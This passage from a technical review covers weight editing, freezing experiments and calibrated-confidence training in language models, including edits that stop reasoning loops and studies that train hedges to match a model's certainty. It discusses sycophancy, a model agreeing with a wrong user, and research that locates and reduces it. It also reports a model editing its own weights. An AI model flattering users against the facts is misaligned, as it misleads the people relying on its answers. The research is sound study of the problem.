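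Syed also tested the edits under the conditions Takehi and colleagues used, with 32,768 tokens and strict scoring. The third column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Edit | Answers finished | Right, of those finished | Right overall | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Training, 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Astra plus half-strength training edit | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

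Astra's edit outscores the 1,398 trained weights at 32k tokens because more of its finished answers are right. At 4k tokens, its strict score is 6.7%, compared with 39.5% for the trained weights. Reporting only one limit could therefore make either edit look better.

In the last row, Syed added the 139,750-weight change at half strength to Astra's edit. He chose the strength from three values using MATH-500 itself, so 62.2% is probably a little high. It is still well above the 52.7% that Yang and colleagues got with a similar number of tokens by turning the reasoning off and voting over three short answers. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and his own makes the model stop once the reasoning is done. The comparisons by Yang and colleagues favour a more modest explanation of Astra's edit, that it lets the model reason at length without getting stuck.

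The trained edits don't appear to have improved the model's mathematics either. With reasoning turned off, the edited models scored between 40.2% and 41.4%, and the unedited model scored 41.0%.

By Syed's account, his edit works much like steering. Of the 1,398 weights, 888 lie in four columns in layers 0, 1 and 2, and the inputs these columns multiply hardly change from token to token. One input averages −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067. If training changes its column by a vector Δ, the layer's output changes by roughly −2.688Δ at every token, which amounts to adding a constant. In many models, training could do this by adjusting constant terms called biases. Qwen3.5-0.8B has no biases in these matrices, so the changes to these columns seem to serve as a substitute.

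To test this, he trained only the four columns, calculated the constant vector that the change implied for each of the three layers, and added these vectors to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model with the added vectors scored 45.8%, the model with the trained columns 42.7%, and the unedited model 11.5%. The model with the added vectors finished fewer answers than the one with the trained columns (57 against 69), so the vectors reproduce the accuracy but not the whole effect.

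The constant push does more than make the model more likely to stop at any moment. Syed gave the unedited model the reasoning that the edited model had finished, and in 94% of cases the unedited model's probability of stopping at the same point was above one half. The unedited model can therefore stop when given a finished solution, but it rarely produces one itself.

### Where the loops come from

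Astra's edit and the trained edit stop the same loops but act in opposite halves of the model. Astra's edit acts at layers 15 and 19, the trained edit acts mainly at layers 0 to 2, and the directions they write are nearly at right angles. Yang and colleagues gave the same task to two more frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which produced different edits again and raised accuracy by 35.1 and 25.7 points.

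Once enough weights are trained, it hardly matters which ones. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights left accuracy at 16.3%, close to the unedited model's score. Training 139,750 randomly chosen weights, still a tiny share of the model, gave 43.4%, about as good as training the carefully chosen ones.

Finding a small weight edit that removes hedging would not show that hedging is located in those weights. As the loops show, several unrelated edits could remove the same hedges, and each would seem to point to a different band. The evidence would be stronger if random edits of equal size failed to remove the hedges and an ablation at α = 1 succeeded, as in Astra's practice tests. Even these results would not rule out contributions from elsewhere in the model.

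### Subtracting a "doubt direction"

All of these edits target repetition or a failure to finish, so they test for a hedge band only indirectly. A loop of "wait, let me verify" is full of hesitation markers, but it is harmful because it never ends. An edit that stops the loop removes hundreds of these markers, even if the model is as ready to express doubt as before. Comparing the rate of hedges and hesitation markers on problems that both the original and edited models finish could separate a change in hedging from the effect of ending loops.

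*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes further editing runs, including one more closely related to hedging. In that run, the editing model built a "doubt direction" and subtracted it from one column of weights in layer 23. The log lists the number of right answers after each attempt.

| Edit | Token limit | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10 channels that write reconsideration | 8k | 6 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
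| Remove 24 channels sensitive to repetition | 8k | 6 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| Subtract half the doubt direction | 8k | 6 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Subtract the doubt direction | 8k | 6 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Subtract twice the doubt direction | 8k | 6 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Subtract the doubt direction | 32k | 9 of 128 | 52 of 128 |

The last row matters most because the editing model held out those 128 questions while it searched for the edit. Removing the reconsideration channels gained only three questions, which could easily be chance. Redirecting one channel in the same layer cut the score from 6 to 1, so editing this layer can also do serious harm.

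Subtracting the doubt direction increased the number of correct answers, but most of the new ones may come from questions on which the model had previously looped without finishing. The unedited model answered only 7% of the 128 questions correctly, which is typical of a model that loops on nearly everything. The direction also came from a model that repeatedly expresses doubt. Selectivity here means the edit's effect on repeated doubts compared with its effect on useful reasoning. It is described in the log as imperfect, which suggests that the edit also disturbed some useful reasoning.

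The layer is also very late in the model. If the model has 24 layers, as Qwen3.5-0.8B does, layer 23 is the last one, because the count starts at 0. No later layer can process the change at the same token, so the edit mainly affects which word comes next. It may therefore work much like banning "wait" during generation, except that the ban applies to fixed words and the edit applies to whatever the doubt direction favours. Both could work without changing the computation that made the model doubtful.

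The strength of the edit mattered more when the model had a higher token limit. On the 48 questions with a 32k-token limit, subtracting the doubt direction raised the number of right answers from 7 to 28, but subtracting twice as much raised it only to 18. Some of the doubt may have been useful, or the stronger edit may have damaged the model in other ways. Counting finished answers at both strengths would help decide between these explanations.

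### A model that edits itself

In Astra's experiment, a very capable model edited a very weak one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters edited itself. It had access to its weights and graded answers, and it could run itself. It diagnosed a failure and edited the weights it judged responsible, without gradients or training. The edited version was 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had never seen.

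A model of this size is less likely to loop than one with 0.8 billion parameters, so better reasoning is a more plausible explanation for the gain than it was for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Unfinished answers could still account for it, however. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B reached their token limit on 4% to 10.5% of the hardest MATH practice problems and on 27% to 40% of AIME problems, almost always without looping. If a model leaves 10% of its answers unfinished, an edit that lets it finish them all, with two-thirds correct, adds 6.7 points. The 6.6-point gain therefore counts as better reasoning only if the share of finished answers stayed about the same, or if the edited model also did better on problems that both versions finished.

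The model also repaired a damaged copy of itself that solved almost nothing. Without seeing the original weights, it brought the copy back to more than 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks. This shows that a model can find a fault someone introduced and edit the weights to restore correct answers on a large scale. A habit such as hedging is a harder target, because training may have spread it over many weights for good reasons.

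Only the largest model in its family managed either task. The smaller ones made no edit or damaged themselves.

### Sycophancy in a single layer

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, is closer to hedging than looping is, because it also concerns what a model will commit to when answering a user. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, located it in one MLP matrix in ten of eleven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

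His method needs no examples of sycophantic and honest answers. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one input direction and writes one output direction with a certain strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The strengths σ are ordered from largest to smallest. Noël picks a layer based on how much stronger its first part is than the rest, then shrinks that part. Shrinking it to zero would be the same as the projection from the start of this section with r = u₁, since (I − u₁·u₁ᵀ)W removes only the first part.

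The more he shrank the strongest part of the matrix, the less often the models sided with the user when they had to choose between two answers. Amplifying it made them sycophantic on neutral prompts. These opposite effects are good evidence that the matrix can control sycophancy, and the effect of shrinking also shows that ordinary sycophancy depends on it. This is stronger evidence for a single location than any of the loop edits provide, although the strongest part of a matrix probably has other functions too.

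The effect on reasoning varied. In Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small Google model, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. Stronger edits weakened some of the models' other capabilities, and the loss was not proportional to the strength of the edit. Noël gives a formula for a safe edit strength that depends only on the weights, so one can calculate it before running the model.

He also sorts models by whether the behaviour is localised, weakly localised or distributed, and uses this to predict whether editing one layer will succeed. A similar survey of hedging would have to allow for some models having a narrow band of layers and others having none. It would also need a different measure of success, because removing a hedge doesn't correct an answer, whereas a less sycophantic answer is usually more correct when the user is wrong.

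## Training or freezing selected parts of the model

A researcher who edits weights without training has to decide both where to change them and what the change should be. Training determines the change, so a researcher can use it to study location alone by freezing some of the weights, training the others, and seeing what the model can still learn.

### The logic of a freezing experiment

Suppose a researcher suspects that layers 18 to 24 control hedging and has a set of well-hedged answers to train on. The researcher could freeze those layers and train the rest of the model. If learning to hedge requires changing those layers, the training should fail. The researcher could also train only those layers, which should succeed if changing them is enough. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights would show whether training those layers works better than training other weights.

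These experiments test where a model can learn a behaviour, which may differ from where it produces the behaviour afterwards. The model still uses frozen weights, so if layers 18 to 24 already produce hedges, they will keep doing so during and after training, and the rest of the model may only have to learn when to trigger those layers. Successful training with a part frozen therefore doesn't show that the part wasn't involved in the behaviour before.

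Training can also change other weights to compensate for the frozen ones. Suppose a frozen neuron multiplies its input by 2 and promotes "perhaps" in proportion to the result. If an earlier layer gives it an input of 1, the push towards "perhaps" is 2. Training can change the earlier layer so that the input becomes 3, which raises the push to 6 without changing the neuron's weights. Training could get the same result by tripling a later layer's response to the neuron's output.

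*What Should We Freeze?* (2026) explains why transformers are especially prone to this. Their frozen neurons usually read from the residual stream, and the trainable weights keep changing what is in it. The DEFT method prevents such changes by cutting the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones, while new neurons can still read from the frozen ones. The freezing methods the paper tested on language models keep the connections into the frozen part.

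A failed run is ambiguous too, because the cause may be the training data. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matches how consistently it answers a question. It used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights W and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix:

W' = W + BA

B and A are narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A with a rank of 16 hold only 131,072 together. The experiment added them to every kind of attention and MLP matrix, but the training still failed. The researchers had kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly, so the confidence targets hardly varied. The training worked once they put back the other 893 of the 2,000 questions. If they had also frozen the MLP blocks in the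 failed run, the failure could have looked like evidence that confidence depends on those blocks.

The same experiment included a control that hedging studies could use. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same confidence targets but shuffled them between questions, so that it could learn to state a confidence but not when to be confident.

### The missing test of a hedge band

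Searches found no experiment that freezes or edits part of a model under the name "hedge band" or "hedging band", and no direct test of the idea. The nearest experiments concern reasoning, sycophancy or stated confidence.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trains selected neurons in one of Google's Gemma models to reduce sycophancy, and the same design would suit hedging. It first trains probes to detect sycophancy from sparse-autoencoder features, then uses the autoencoder's decoder to convert the probes' weights into a score for each MLP neuron. During training, a mask sets the gradient (which determines how each weight changes) to zero for all but the selected neurons, so only those neurons' input and output weights can change.

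An experiment on hedging could use a hedging probe to select neurons, train only those, and compare the results with training the same number of random neurons. It would also need a reverse run that freezes the selected neurons and trains the others. Measuring both hedging and the share of right answers in each run would show whether changing the same neurons affects both.

### Freezing everything but the attention output

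The best-known freezing study of reasoning, *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, NeurIPS 2025), proposes that the output projection, or o_proj, is either the most important module for reasoning or the only one responsible for it. This matrix occurs in every layer. In each attention head, query and key weights determine which earlier tokens to read, and value weights determine what to take from them. The o_proj matrix then writes the result to the residual stream.

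They first compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, o_proj had changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix. But a large change doesn't make a module important. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed layers from models before and after several kinds of post-training, and concluded that the same layers remained most important for mathematics. So training can improve a model's reasoning without changing which layers the reasoning depends on.

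Shao and Wu also swapped modules between models without further training. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved two. With o_proj from the reasoning version, it solved six, one fewer than the reasoning version. It solved none when they instead replaced either its query, key and value weights or its MLP blocks. The gain of four problems suggests that o_proj may matter for reasoning, but the failures are weak evidence about where reasoning happens. The model with the new MLP blocks wrote repetitive nonsense, presumably because those blocks received inputs they had not been trained for.

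In models with about 7 billion parameters or more, swapping o_proj still made answers longer but did not notably improve results on hard mathematics. Shao and Wu suspected a mismatch in the normalisation weights, so they instead trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions, freezing different parts of the model in each version. The normalisation weights, the input vectors for tokens and the final scoring matrix could change in every trained version. The table shows percentage accuracy.

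| Trained, besides those weights | Trainable weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Nothing else | 1.5 billion | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| o_proj | 3.2 billion | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| All four attention projections | 5.6 billion | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| Everything | 32.8 billion | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Training o_proj produced most of the improvement on mathematics. It matched full training on AIME and gave about three-quarters of full training's gain on MATH-500, but only a third of the gain on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

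The comparison supports the claim that changing o_proj is enough to learn much of this reasoning, at least when the input vectors and scoring matrix can change too. It can't show that o_proj is necessary, because it doesn't include a model trained with o_proj frozen and everything else free. It also doesn't test whether changing an equal number of MLP weights instead might have worked just as well.

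The study provides little evidence about hesitation. Shao and Wu tested the models with a setting that adds "Wait" when a model is about to stop reasoning, up to twice per problem. Because this setting supplied some of the hesitation markers, the scores don't show whether training o_proj made the models re-check their work more often on their own. Even if it did, o_proj is present at every depth, so the result would link hesitation to a type of weight rather than a band of layers.

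### Thirty attention heads

*Where CoT Reasoning Commits* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower experiment that did include random controls. The researchers trained 30 attention heads at a time and froze everything else. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the 30 heads contain 62.9 million weights, about 0.9% of the model.

They chose the heads by measuring how strongly each one favoured a particular answer to multiple-choice questions. At each step of the reasoning, they applied the logit lens to the head's output, kept only the scores for the answer letters, and turned these into probabilities. They then calculated the entropy:

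H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Zhang and colleagues call heads with consistently low entropy "steadfast" and heads with consistently high entropy "wavering". With four options, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of about 0.17, and four equal probabilities give the maximum, 1.39. They ranked the heads by how often each met these criteria in 40 example questions. The ranking was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.973 between random halves of the questions.

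A head "wavers" here when it gives the answer letters nearly equal scores, which has nothing to do with the model writing "perhaps". Such scores may not reflect uncertainty either, since a head that handles punctuation, or one that adds very little to the residual stream, would also produce them.

The table shows percentage accuracy on three sets of questions, with LLaMA-2-7B-chat first and Qwen3-8B second.

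| Trained weights | CoT-Collection | AQUA-RAT | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 / 79.3 | 20.4 / 53.1 | 44.0 / 71.0 |
| 30 steadfast heads | 65.9 / 82.2 | 24.4 / 59.4 | 48.0 / 77.0 |
| 30 random heads | 66.4 / 84.5 | 22.9 / 59.9 | 55.6 / 79.3 |
| 30 wavering heads | 69.6 / 84.9 | 25.9 / 61.2 | 59.0 / 80.0 |
| LoRA | 67.2 / 85.7 | 18.8 / 61.4 | 59.1 / 79.0 |
| All weights | 70.9 / 82.9 | 27.5 / 55.5 | 57.0 / 79.0 |

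Zhang and colleagues report that training only the wavering heads recovers over 98% of the performance of full training. On CoT-Collection, for example, LLaMA scores 69.6% this way and 70.9% with full training. But the 98% includes performance the model had before training, when it scored 54.2%. Training the wavering heads achieves 92% of the improvement from full training, and training random heads achieves 73%.

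Wavering heads beat random ones in all six comparisons, by 3.0 to 3.4 points in LLaMA but only 0.4 to 1.3 in Qwen. So there is some advantage in choosing them, but in Qwen almost any 30 heads would do. (LLaMA's AQUA-RAT scores are hard to interpret because the questions have five options, and the untrained model was at chance.)

The researchers attribute the advantage to the training signal. When a model is already confident and right, the error is close to zero, so training has little to correct. They argue that this is often the case for steadfast heads, while wavering heads have more room to change. Consistent with this, entropy fell by an average of 0.098 in the wavering heads after training and by 0.012 in the steadfast ones. However, their argument only covers which heads are easiest to train, and the steadfast heads may still matter more to the untrained model's answers.

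Random weights also did well in Syed's experiments on loops, once there were enough of them. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, two independent runs edited the same matrix without training. One changed 1,023 values and gained 29.45 points on MATH-500, and the other changed 1,981,083 values and gained a similar 27.30 points.

### Training hedges to match the model's answers

Training can change hedging effectively if it doesn't matter where in the model the change happens. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model on its own answers after adding hedges that reflect how consistently it gives them.

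Suppose a model answers "Canberra" six times out of ten and "Sydney" four times. The method compares each answer with the other nine. Each Canberra answer agrees with five of them, which gives a confidence of 0.56, and a fixed table converts this to "likely". Each Sydney answer agrees with three, and its confidence of 0.33 becomes "somewhat doubtful". The training set then contains six Canberra answers worded as "likely" and four Sydney answers worded as "somewhat doubtful".

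The training uses no answer key, so the data favours Canberra over Sydney only to the extent that the model already does. If the training works perfectly, the model will still answer "Sydney" 40% of the time, but it will express doubt when it does. By design, then, the method should not change how often the model is correct.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers compare D, how decisive each claim sounds, with C, the model's confidence in it. Each claim scores 1 − |D − C|, so a claim that sounds 60% certain when the model's confidence is 80% scores 0.8. They average the scores within each range of confidence, then average those results. A score of 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to confidence.

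OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, before training and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. It scored 0.78 after training with hedges worked into the sentence, and 0.73 after training with hedges added as a separate sentence, such as "It is likely". The gains carried over to two other sets of factual questions, where the model trained with hedges inside the sentence scored 0.76 and 0.77.

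Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Even this figure depends on lenient scoring, which counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model wrote that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. Such an answer would count as right if the name were correct, although most readers would take it as a denial.

Since confidence here means consistency, a model that always answers "Sydney" would learn to say that Sydney is certain.

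### Training stated confidence from a probe

A probe trained on right and wrong answers can provide a better target than consistency. *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, a 2026 paper, reports that probes on a model's activations separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of eight models. The same models stated an average confidence of around 95% to 99%, whether or not they were right. The researchers used LoRA to train the model to state the probe's output for each answer as its confidence.

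They added trainable matrices to the attention keys, the output projection and all three MLP projections, and left the queries, values and final scoring matrix unchanged. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence then recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A result above 100% means the stated confidence did better than the probe that supplied its targets. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap. That figure is based on the probabilities the model gave to different confidence ratings, not on the rating it wrote.

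The paper interprets the original problem as one of routing, in which the model has the information but doesn't pass it to the token where it states its confidence. Patching at that token changed confidence as expected 91% of the time in one direction and 89% in the other, while patching in the middle of the question did no better than chance. The paper reports that 83% of answers stayed the same, but the other 17% is a sizeable share for a change meant to affect only confidence.

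This doesn't show that confidence is produced in the keys, output projections and MLP blocks, because the frozen queries and values received different inputs once the other matrices had changed. The researchers write that they haven't traced the effect to specific components. They found that patching worked better the deeper the layer, with almost no exceptions. This is expected at the token where a model writes its rating, as in Kumaran and colleagues' results for Gemma.

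*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, further supports the routing account. It trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose between answering a question and delegating it, using only "answer" and "delegate" as labels. Afterwards, the model's stated confidence also matched its uncertainty about the answer more closely, although it had not been trained to give confidence ratings. Changing activations along the relevant directions affected the ratings and largely preserved accuracy.

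### When training changes the reasoning too

Training a model on confidence labels can also change the rest of its answers. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues trained models on problems paired with confidence labels but no examples of reasoning. The trained models wrote longer answers when their confidence was low, with phrases such as "recalculate" and "let me doublecheck", and shorter answers when it was high. Their reasoning also became more accurate. The re-checks may have corrected errors, but some of the gain could have come from writing out more steps, whether or not those steps involved doubt.

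Progressive confidence shaping, a reinforcement learning method from May 2026, rewards confidence that grows gradually as a model reasons and penalises early commitment to an answer. A model that commits early may spend the rest of its reasoning justifying that answer. The method uses no external labels or separate reward model. On Countdown, a number puzzle, accuracy rose by 42 percentage points, from about 19% to 61%, and the share of flawed reasoning fell by 48 points. On AIME problems, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right rose by 6.6 points.

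Correctness rose far more here than in the studies of stated confidence. But the reward is based on when a model commits to an answer, which may not show in its wording. The training also made models more likely to mention misleading material from their prompts in their reasoning, when they might otherwise have used it without saying so.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, published in April, compared training a model to rate its confidence at the end with training it to write a fixed uncertainty marker during its reasoning. For the rating, a model that states confidence p receives 2p − p² if its answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

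q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

This is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. At q = 0.7, a stated confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, and a confidence of 1 earns only 0.40. An honest model earns q², so the reward also encourages it to find better answers. (*Rewarding Doubt* uses a logarithmic reward with the same purpose.)

Accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the calibration error fell from 38.3 to 4.9 percentage points. The type of training affected correctness. On five sets of questions, two methods that trained the model to copy confidence labels reduced its exact-match accuracy from 24.5% to between 21.1% and 22.4%, while training with the reward above raised accuracy to 27.4%.

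The reward for a right answer was 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer was −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the answer has probability q of being right and writing the marker doesn't affect it, the average reward is 3.5q with the marker and 5q − 2(1 − q), or 7q − 2, without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when q is below about 57%. The marker is closer to a trained hedge than a rating is, because the model chooses when to write it.

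Accuracy rose from 17.67% to 28.53% across six datasets, but the share of responses with a final answer line also rose, from 58.90% to 99.93%. If responses without that line were counted as wrong, the original model was right on about 30.0% of the answers it finished and the trained model on 28.5%. Finishing more answers could therefore explain the whole gain, as it explained most of the gain from Astra's edit. The lower rate among finished answers doesn't necessarily mean the trained model's reasoning got worse, because it may also have been finishing harder questions.

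The marker became more informative about errors, as the share of wrong answers that came with one rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Both the marker and the rating can also improve answers if another system acts on them. When Guo and colleagues used them to decide when to look up evidence, the models answered 41.6% of questions correctly with the rating and 40.9% with the marker, compared with 28.4% for a method that always looked up evidence. Part of that difference comes from the training itself.

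The two kinds of training affected the model's activations differently. The activations kept almost the same geometry in every layer at the token where the model states its confidence, but at the marker they moved further from the original model's in the later layers. A probe near the marker predicted wrong answers best in the middle layers, rather than in the later layers that training changed most. Some change in the later layers is unsurprising, because the model had to learn to write a marker it had rarely used before.

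Despite this contrast, both kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar places, mainly the value and output projections of attention and the MLP matrices. A comparison of weights like Shao and Wu's would therefore have picked out much the same modules in both models.
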